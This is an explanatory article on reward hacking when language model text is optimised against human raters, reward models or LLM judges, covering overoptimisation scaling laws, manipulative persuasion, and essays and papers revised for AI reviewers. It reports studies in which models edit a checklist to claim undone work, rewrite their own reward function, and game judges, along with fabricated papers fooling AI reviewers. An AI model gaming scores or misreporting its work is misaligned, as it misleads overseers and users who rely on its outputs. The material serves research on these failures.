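# Safety risks of optimising language model text against human or automated feedback

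## How text is optimised against a feedback signal, and why the signal can mislead

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. After its first training, on large collections of text, it mostly continues a prompt in the style of the web pages it learned from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this first stage of training, produced the right name and then a run of fragments about governors, treaties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training that included human preferences, answered in two sentences. Developers bring about this change largely by scoring text and using the scores to obtain better text. People who write with a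 finished model do something similar when they ask for ten versions of a letter and keep the one that a colleague or another model rates highest.

Optimising text against a score is a safety concern because the score reflects what the scorer noticed and liked, which overlaps with what the developer wanted but is seldom identical to it. A little optimisation usually improves both the score and the text, but a lot can raise the score while making the text worse, or more likely to please, convince or fool the scorer.

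The feedback signal is any score, vote, rating or written comment used to decide which text is better, and the evaluator is the person or model that supplies it. The target is what the developer or user wants from the text, such as a correct answer. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the target.

### Four ways of using a score

Suppose a tax office wants a chatbot to answer questions about a form. The model drafts an answer on whether a home office is deductible, an evaluator marks it from 1 to 10, and the mark shapes the next answer. The evaluator may be a member of staff, an LLM judge (a language model instructed to score or compare texts), or a reward model. A reward model has learned from past ratings to predict new ones, so it can score millions of drafts cheaply.

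Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use the feedback signal. The model writes n answers to the same question independently, the evaluator scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The method doesn't change the model, so it needs no training, but it uses extra computing time for every answer returned.

Iterative refinement repeatedly revises a single draft. The evaluator gives the draft a score and comments (such as "vague about the threshold"), the model rewrites the answer with those comments in its prompt, and the evaluator scores it again. The loop runs until the score stops rising or the budget runs out. Here too the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) do not change, but each draft builds on the last, so after enough rounds the text can be very different from anything the model would have written at the first attempt.

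A developer can make the improvement permanent by collecting high-scoring answers and fine-tuning the model to reproduce them. Meta did this with Llama 2, using the winners of best-of-n selection as training examples, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of texts and raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one.

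Reinforcement learning likewise changes the weights, and it uses the scores of poor texts as well as good ones. When those scores derive from human judgements, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes its basic form in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

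Two algorithms are common for that last step. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a value network estimates the expected score at each point in the text. Training makes tokens more probable if they led to a higher score than expected and less probable if they led to a lower one, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value network. As *DAPO* (2025) describes, the model instead writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8 become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. *FIPO* (2026) stresses that every token in the top answer gets the same credit, including tokens that had nothing to do with the high score. Because GRPO only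 compares answers within a group, training also makes the best of four bad answers more probable.

Both algorithms commonly include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the simplest version, the developer takes the distance between the current model and the starting one and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. GRPO adds the same term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A high score then counts for less if the model had to change a lot to reach it. According to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the penalty's main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, by keeping the language model's output similar to the texts on which the reward model was trained.

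### True reward, human approval and the trained proxy

"Reward" can mean three things in such a pipeline, which *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes. The true reward is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer about the home office. Establishing it can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. Human approval is the rating individual raters give when they have a few minutes for each text. The trained proxy is an automatic imitation of that approval, usually a reward model, and is the only one of the three that acts on the language model during training.

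People who rate text in a hurry take shortcuts. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on such ratings will reproduce these biases and add mistakes of its own where it has few training examples.

If the text exploits only the proxy's mistakes, people can usually see that something has gone wrong and reject the result. Wen and colleagues give the example of a summarising model that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap but produced barely readable summaries. If the text exploits a weakness that the proxy shares with the raters, it passes human inspection too. In their own experiment, RLHF raised human approval but barely changed correctness. More ratings or a larger reward model can help with the first problem by bringing the proxy closer to human approval,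 but they don't solve the second because they don't make human approval more accurate. Reward hacking is the general name for a rise in the proxy score without a matching rise in the target, or with a fall in it.

### Goodhart's law in two worked examples

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Here, the target is the proxy, the measure that people try to increase. Two small calculations show how much of this effect comes from selection alone, without training or any intention to deceive. In both, the model writes 16 answers and only the highest-scoring one is used. The scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the best of 16 independent draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

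Suppose first that an evaluator is conscientious but imprecise, so its score is the sum of quality and an independent random error, each with a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the winning score lies on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean. Because half of the variance comes from quality, half of the gain does too. Selection therefore raises quality by 1.25 on average, half as much as the score suggests, and the other 1.25 is random error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule that the real share of the gain equals quality's share of the variance. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most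 overestimated the item's value.

Suppose hurried staff now score the drafts, and their score is accuracy plus bluff, where bluff is everything that makes an answer sound right whether or not it is. Accuracy has a variance of 1 and bluff a variance of 4, so drafts differ more in how convincing they sound than in how correct they are. The two correlate at −0.6, because a draft that admits where the tax rules are unclear tends to be more accurate and less impressive.

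- The covariance of accuracy and bluff is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2.
- The variance of the score is 1 + 4 − 2 × 1.2 = 2.6, which gives a standard deviation of 1.61.
- The winning score lies 1.77 × 1.61 = 2.85 above the mean.
- The covariance of accuracy with the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so accuracy changes by 1.77 × (−0.2 / 1.61) = −0.22.

The office sees a larger improvement than it did with the imprecise evaluator, but bluff has risen by 3.07 and taxpayers get a less accurate answer. With more candidates, accuracy falls further. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the score rises by 5.2 while accuracy drops by 0.40.

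Accuracy falls only when its covariance with bluff is negative and larger in magnitude than its own variance, which can happen only if drafts vary more in bluff than in accuracy. If both variances were 1 and the correlation stayed the same, accuracy would rise by 0.79. A careful developer might also catch the problem before any selection, since score and accuracy already correlate at −0.12, and an expert check of a thousand ordinary drafts would probably reveal it.

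The harder case is a score that tracks quality well across ordinary drafts but stops doing so for drafts far from the ordinary. This cannot happen with normal distributions, where the relation between score and quality is a straight line, so selecting for a higher score either always improves quality or always reduces it. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may rate longer answers higher without limit, and selection then favours answers that are too long. Checking ordinary drafts cannot reveal this problem, which is why so much of the research concerns how far optimisation has moved a model from where it started.

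### Measuring the distance from the starting model

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a starting model p and an optimised model q it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln [ q(y) / p(y) ],

with the sum running over all possible texts y. In words: draw texts from the optimised model, note for each one how many times likelier it has become, and average the logarithms. The unit is the nat, and identical models are 0 nats apart. If a model says yes or no with equal probability and optimisation makes it always say yes, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

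Best-of-n selection produces a distribution of texts whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. If all the texts the starting model might write are ranked by score on a scale from 0 to 1, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws has a density of n·u^(n−1) at rank u, which is concentrated near the top, and the average logarithm of that density is ln n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16 this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates.

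Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. In the yes-or-no case, where yes always scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats however many candidates one draws, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing. As long as n is not enormous, the formula is nearly exact for long answers, which a model almost never repeats word for word. It does not cover iterative refinement, where each draft depends on the previous one.

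Training maximises the average reward minus a drift penalty, which is the KL divergence multiplied by a constant λ that the developer chooses. The ideal solution multiplies each text's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With λ = 1, if one text scores 3 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about twentyfold. A smaller λ makes the result depend more on the reward and less on the starting model.

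### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues set out in 2022 to measure what happens to the true reward along this distance. Human labels would have cost too much, so they gave the part of the human raters to a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. From its verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers (a tenth of them held back for testing) they trained smaller proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and read off the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

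- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α represents the early gains and β the rate at which they erode. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further selection lowers the gold score even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Somewhat unexpectedly, a larger language model did not overoptimise more.

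They found that the drift penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping the training early. They warn that this could depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar effect, so a budget in nats that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

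The study uses the gold model in place of people, so its curves measure the gap between approval and the proxy trained to predict it, not the gap between approval and truth. Gao and colleagues also expected that the curves might not hold for models capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, which the GPT-3 series was not.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model, although a plain parabola in d did about as well. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways the true reward can respond to stronger selection: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. (The imprecise evaluator and the bluffing drafts are examples of steady improvement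 and steady decline.) Their theorem allows at most one turning point, but in practice it requires a fairly regular relation between score and quality. Where it holds, a developer who has some true scores can use their algorithm to search for the best setting. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the rise and fall with several reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This evidence is valuable because the answers can be marked right or wrong without a gold model. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar-looking answers from each score removed the fall over the range tested.

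Recent work extends or corrects the 2022 results on three points. The first is the effect of the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the problem as choosing among responses with normally distributed rewards, using M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. In this model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed roughly σ√(2 · min(K, ln pM)), where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given question. Best-of-16 selection uses 1.84 nats, so with plenty of data the ceiling is √(2 × 1.84) = 1.92 standard deviations, close to the 1.77 that selecting on the true reward would achieve. Once K exceeds ln pM, further optimisation does not raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

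More data raises this ceiling very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by a factor of only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per question. When the labels contained no noise, the square-root form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0 per cent against 99.2), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root form.

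Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback k times during optimisation should add β·d·ln k to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulation. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

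Developers who choose the evaluator that is most accurate on a fixed dataset may end up training a worse model. Gao and colleagues had seen weak evidence that two reward models with equal accuracy on held-out data would hold up equally well under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found otherwise when they tested LLM judges of creative writing. On a fixed set of human stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. But when the judges supplied the feedback for training, those that answered at once produced the better-rated writers in seven of eight matched settings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating (on an Elo scale, as in chess) rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached by the same step with an untrained judge.

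Raychev and colleagues are cautious about what caused this, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, the gold judge had learned from Reddit votes, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, high accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence that a judge can be trusted in a training loop.

### When the errors have heavy tails

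Kwa and colleagues ask whether a drift penalty can guarantee a good result when the reward is partly wrong. They treat the proxy score as true utility plus an error, and the answer depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the proxy score is heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed, there are models with an arbitrarily high proxy score, almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more true utility than the starting model had. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Such a model can behave like the starting model, except that with a small probability c/t it writes a text whose error exceeds t. These texts add at least c to the average score, however large t is, and add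 roughly (c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(error > t)] to the KL divergence. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the added divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. With a normal error, the logarithm grows as the square of t, so the added divergence increases with t. The theorem shows that such models exist and incur almost no KL penalty, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow.

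Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed, true utility rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that utility has no upper bound and the error is independent of it. In the tax-office example, every distribution is normal and therefore light-tailed, but accuracy still falls because bluff and accuracy are not independent. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice.

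They also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for tens of thousands of random sequences and model-written texts looked mostly normal, with one ambiguous case. A deliberate search for extreme inputs found little to exploit. Using the highest-scoring input one time in a hundred would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by 0.03. Both models are fairly small, and later ones may differ. A bounded score, such as a mark from 1 to 10, makes catastrophic Goodhart impossible but does not reduce bluffing.

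### Persuasion, manipulation and the score for being convinced

For persuasive text, the feedback signal is often a change in the reader, such as a shift in opinion or a purchase. Even a perfect measurement of that change leaves out how it came about, which is also important.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes two forms of persuasion, rational and manipulative. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It includes deception, which means planting false beliefs, but it can also rely only on true statements, for example by playing on someone's fear.

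Both definitions require that the output is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They differ only in the means. A score for whether the reader was convinced measures only what the definitions share. Suppose one message sells flood insurance with a map of past floods in the street, and another with an invented story about a drowned neighbour. If both readers buy, both messages score 1. More data cannot fix this, because even a reward model that predicted purchases perfectly would not measure how the readers were convinced. Optimisation favours the more effective message, so the share of invention and pressure grows wherever they move readers further than evidence does. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found this pattern in models trained only on the size of the belief shift, and attributed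 it to a reward that does not separate acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that, under natural conditions, almost any consequentialist objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophic outcomes. An objective is consequentialist if it judges an agent by outcomes rather than judging its actions directly. The paper also argues that the right limit on capability averts catastrophe and still yields valuable results. The theorem concerns systems far more capable than a chatbot that sells insurance, but the distinction still applies to the chatbot, because whether a customer was convinced is an outcome, while manipulation is a property of the chatbot's actions.

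Asking readers afterwards whether they felt manipulated would catch clumsy cases but could miss others, because on many accounts manipulation is covert, and people cannot report what they have not noticed. Judging the text itself is more promising but also difficult. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame the client about his body in the same conversation. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm. Someone may give a parent good reasons to serve a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to it.

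## Essays and research papers revised to satisfy a model reviewer

A language model can hack a reward through iterative refinement, without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with college application essays. The researchers used one model to both write and judge the essays, and paid people to grade the results. Similar loops now produce and revise research papers, with an automated reviewer as the judge.

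### College essays with one model as author and judge

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays from a public collection that dates from 2019, when applicants are unlikely to have had a language model's help. GPT-3.5 acted as both judge and author in one set of runs, and GPT-4 did so in another. In each round, the judge commented on the current essay and used a rubric to give it marks from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality. The author then rewrote the essay in response. Five rounds gave six versions of each essay, including the original.

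The author and the judge could each see either the last round or the last three, which made four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, every model produced 92 essay histories and 460 rewritten essays.

Twenty-three graders from the freelancing site Upwork applied the same rubric. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught humanities, and all had done a trial round on essays of known quality. Three of them marked each essay, and no grader saw two versions from the same revision history, so they could not give credit for effort or progress. Pan and colleagues also ran an offline judge, which used the same model and rubric but saw one essay at a time, without the conversation, and had no influence on later drafts.

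With GPT-3.5, the humans and the judge in the loop gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose and levelled off well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. The offline judge's marks stayed close to the human marks, so using a model as the judge does not by itself explain the gap. Conventions was the only criterion on which the judge in the loop and the humans agreed that the essays kept improving. On the other criteria, the human marks stopped rising after one rewrite or fell in the later rounds.

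In one of the published histories, a student writes about a choral speaking team whose members skipped a practice, and about learning to inspire them instead of forcing them. After the first rewrite, the judge gave the essay 7 for depth and asked how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. GPT-3.5 then replaced some plain words with grander ones ("heavy" rain became "torrential"). It also added two sentences to state that the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style, placing them after the joke that had ended the original. The judge raised depth to 9, although the essay recounted nothing new. In the next round GPT-3.5 returned the text unchanged, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and details from 9 to 7, so some of the change in its scores was noise.

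The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The GPT-4 judge also gave higher marks than the humans did, especially in the middle rounds, but the human marks rose towards the end too.

### Shared history and shared blind spots

For GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores depended heavily on which rounds the author and the judge were given. The gap was clear when both were given only the last round, and wider when both were given the last three. When one was given a single round and the other three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. One of the two then had more text than in the single-round setting, so the length of the history cannot have caused the single-round gap.

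Pan and colleagues suggest that because the author and judge are the same model, they rely on the same shortcuts and make the same mistakes about what a good essay is, so the judge marks a change as an improvement when the author has wrongly treated it as one. A shared history might strengthen this effect, because it pushes both towards the same misreading of the rubric and makes the instructions that separate their roles a smaller part of the prompt.

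The offline judge complicates this explanation. It had the same weights as the author, and presumably the same blind spots, yet its scores agreed with the humans' scores. The conversation itself must therefore matter. A simpler explanation is that a judge that sees its own earlier advice may reward a revision for following it. The runs in which the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one are evidence against this, since that judge could still see its advice. But each setting contained only 23 essays, too few for the lack of a significant gap to show that there was none.

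Pan and colleagues never paired an author with a judge from a different model, so the study cannot show whether that would help. It also covers only one kind of writing, with the graders' taste used as a proxy for quality, and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that are now several generations old. Comparing two models is not enough to establish that the problem shrinks as models improve. Hiding the conversation from the judge is a simple precaution, and the offline marks make it look promising. But the offline judge never guided a revision, and an author that receives its comments round after round could still adapt to its preferences.

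Another study from 2024, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Alexander Pan and three co-authors, found a side effect of a similar loop. As Jane Pan and colleagues summarise it, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. Jane Pan and colleagues distinguish this from their own result because toxicity was a second objective that the engagement score was not meant to measure. The consequence is much the same for a developer who wants posts that are both popular and civil.

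### Later tests of hacking without training

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found that more capable models gamed a score more often, the opposite of the trend in the essay study. In one of their tasks, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to claim research work it had not done. In runs with reflection, the model saw its reward after each failed attempt, reflected on how to do better and tried again. GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2 per cent of the runs with reflection. Among the other three models, which included OpenAI's o1-preview, the rate was as high as 97 per cent.

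The two results need not conflict, because capability may help a model use whatever ways of getting a high score are available. In the checklist task, cheating was the only way to succeed, so a more capable model found it sooner. In the essay task, a better writer could also raise its marks by writing a better essay.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its successful attempts. When those attempts involved reflection, the model occasionally rewrote its own reward function in a later task in two of three repetitions. This never happened when the training examples came from single attempts. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a trick a model discovers in conversation can become lasting behaviour if developers train it on that conversation.

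The essay study left open whether a judge from a different model would notice the errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides evidence on this question. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school mathematics answers, without giving the judge a reference solution. The pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted wrong answers, and a panel that required all three families to agree still accepted 55 per cent of them. Unlike the essay study, this experiment changed the model's weights, and it suppressed the model's reasoning. Zhou also shows that the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that was right 95 per cent of the time could have a pass rate at most 5 points above its accuracy. Within those limits, the result suggests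 that a judge from another developer offers only partial protection.

An optimiser can also rewrite a model's standing instructions and keep whichever version the judge prefers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading sentence from a refinement loop may spoil just one. But people can read a prompt and restore an earlier version, which is much harder to do with a model's weights.

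*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such a case in a system that reports defects in code. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a block of vocabulary the judge favoured. Wahi reports that the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The developers had also overestimated a judge of their own, which agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories they had used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories.

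### Research papers written and revised for an automated reviewer

Developers of automated research systems use reviewer scores to train models, select papers, guide revisions and compare versions of their own systems. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used them to train a model and select papers. They trained the reviewer, CycleReviewer, on reviews of more than 4,000 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. A second model wrote three papers from the same list of references, and the papers CycleReviewer scored highest and lowest formed a pair for preference training similar to DPO. They repeated this process with new papers from each newly trained model. To save time, they had the writing model invent its experimental results. CycleReviewer was given only the manuscript and could not check whether the results were true, so the training could reward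 invented results for looking convincing.

Preference training raised the average score only slightly, from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10. Keeping the best of 100 papers raised it to 7.02, above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to papers that conferences had accepted. Weng and colleagues then asked three experienced reviewers to read ten of the selected papers each. They gave an average score of 4.8, compared with the 6.4 that human reviewers had given to papers accepted at ICLR 2024. CycleReviewer therefore rated the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted work, while people rated them 1.6 points below it. The experts read no unselected papers from the same model, so it is unclear whether selection made the papers worse or improved them by less than the score implied.

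The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI developed with university researchers, generates ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. The original version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), archived its reviews for use in later research. In the current version, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses the most promising experiments at each stage, and an automated reviewer scores the finished paper. Yamada and colleagues use these scores to compare versions of the system. Papers written with newer models or more computing time score higher.

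These trends could mean that the research is getting better or that newer models write more persuasively, and the reviewer's scores cannot distinguish between the two. Human reviewers assessed only three papers, which the team submitted to an ICLR 2025 workshop after selecting the most promising work at every stage. One averaged 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

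In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an automated reviewer to guide a model's revisions of 30 papers, 25 that ICLR had rejected and 5 borderline acceptances. The model was given each paper's manuscript, code and conference reviews, and could run new experiments as well as rewrite the text. The automated reviewer read each new version, and its comments guided the next, for five rounds in all. As in the essay runs where the gap lost its significance, the revising model kept every earlier draft and review, while the reviewer started afresh each time.

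The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best version of each. Vats and colleagues also had the papers scored by Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI system whose comments the author never saw. Its average rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a little over half the first reviewer's increase. The researchers conclude that the papers really improved and that the author had not simply adapted to one reviewer.

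The winner's curse probably inflates both gains, because each is the best of several later scores minus a single score for the original. Random error does not fully explain the gains, since average scores also rose from round to round, and they rose much less when the author worked from a fixed prompt instead of reviews. A more serious concern is that both reviewers are language models and could make the same errors, as Zhou's judges did.

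The kinds of criticism that revision resolved are some evidence that the papers really improved. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments and unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 complaints about novelty or significance. A model that was only learning to please its reviewer would presumably have persuaded it to drop more of the complaints about novelty or significance. Not every system that revises papers for a score can add new evidence. Vats and colleagues describe another system, APRES, which is allowed to change only a paper's presentation and optimises it against a rubric that predicts citations.

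Authors can also revise their own papers in response to a model reviewer. *AiraXiv* (2026) presents a platform where people and AI systems post papers and receive AI reviews in about ten hours. Resubmitted papers generally had higher median scores, which the paper attributes to authors using the feedback to improve their work. But the scores came from the same review process as the feedback, so they could equally reflect authors learning what raises the reviewer's scores.

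### How closely automated reviewers match human ones

On existing papers, the better automated reviewers predict conference decisions about as well as human reviewers predict each other's.

| Reviewer | Agreement with human decisions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Scientist*, GPT-4o | 70% | 73% for humans |
| CycleReviewer, Weng and colleagues | 74.2% | 75.4% for individual experts |
| Current AI Scientist, Yamada and colleagues | 69% balanced accuracy (papers up to 2024), 66% (2025) | 66% for humans |
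| AppliedScientist's reviewer, Vats and colleagues | 76.2% | 71.1% for Stanford Reviewer |

The rows come from different sets of papers, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. The human figures for the two AI Scientist reviewers come from a different conference, NeurIPS, which sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees as an experiment.

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so it doesn't show which kind of error a reviewer makes more often. In the NeurIPS experiment, reviewers wrongly accepted 17 per cent of rejected papers and wrongly rejected 52 per cent of accepted ones. By contrast, the current AI Scientist's reviewer rejects only 17 per cent of accepted papers, but it accepts 45 per cent of the rejected ones up to 2024 and 52 per cent of those from 2025, about as many as random decisions would. Wrongly accepting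 papers is the worse error for optimisation, because it leaves many ways to score well with a paper that people would reject.

Automated reviewers are not always lenient. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that, in an outside test, the original AI Scientist's reviewer rejected all seven papers the system wrote. It also found that the reviews were well structured but lacked depth, and that the reviewer could not interpret figures or tables.

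### Convincing papers without research behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model reviewers would accept papers that deserved to be rejected. GPT-5 wrote the papers without running any experiments, using tactics such as claiming extraordinary gains or making a show of statistical rigour. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, which counted as accepted if its average score reached a threshold. Jiang and colleagues used 200 real submissions to set the threshold so that it reproduced the 32 per cent acceptance rate of ICLR 2025.

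Between 32 and 67 per cent of the fabricated papers passed, depending on the technique used. At a slightly lower threshold, where a real paper would have had an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers, 49 to 82 per cent passed. Claiming extraordinary gains worked best at both thresholds.

The reviewers' scores often contradicted their comments. The model o3 raised integrity concerns most often, in 26 to 51 per cent of papers depending on the device, but still gave acceptance-level scores to 26 to 52 per cent of the papers it had flagged. When Jiang and colleagues added a fabrication check to every review, the share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent.

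The study doesn't show that human reviewers would have done better, because none read these papers and people would also struggle to recognise a consistent fabrication from the text alone. GPT-5 received no feedback from the model reviewers, so the acceptance rates show how exploitable those reviewers were before any optimisation against them.

Better presentation can also raise the score of a paper whose research is real. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) describes a case in which an AI reviewer's score rose from 3 to 6 out of 10 while the experiments and results stayed the same. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses controlled rewriting to measure how sensitive reviewers are to rhetoric. It warns that the same procedure could help authors tailor manuscripts to AI reviewers, and that a higher score does not prove scientific merit.

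### Rules for AI reviewing

*AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (2026) cites an analysis of publishers' policies across disciplines, which found that some journals prohibit AI-generated reviews while others encourage AI assistance with particular tasks. According to Weng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024, ICLR 2025 and ACL, a conference on language processing, were among the venues that began requiring authors to declare their use of language models. ICLR's leadership consented to the AI Scientist's three workshop submissions. Reviewers knew that some papers came from an AI system but not which ones, and the team had decided in advance to withdraw all three whatever the outcome.

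Some authors have reportedly hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. A rule against hidden text can address this, but not rewrites that only make a paper look stronger, because they resemble ordinary editing. Detectors of machine-written text have a similar limitation. Weng and colleagues released one that identifies papers written by their system with about 98 per cent accuracy, but it cannot show whether anyone ran the experiments.

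Jiang and colleagues propose that no paper with an integrity warning should be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning. This would stop a high score from cancelling out a reviewer's own suspicions, but it depends on the warnings being reasonably accurate. In their test on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, when o3 checked for fabrication as part of the review, it flagged 82 per cent of the fabricated papers and 45 per cent of the real ones. The other two models flagged none of the fabricated papers.

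## Answers tuned to automated graders and public leaderboards

Evaluators also score models to rank them. Customers, journalists and investors compare models by their places on public leaderboards, so a developer benefits from a higher place even if its model is no more useful. Evaluation gaming is reward hacking that inflates a score others use to judge a system or a text.

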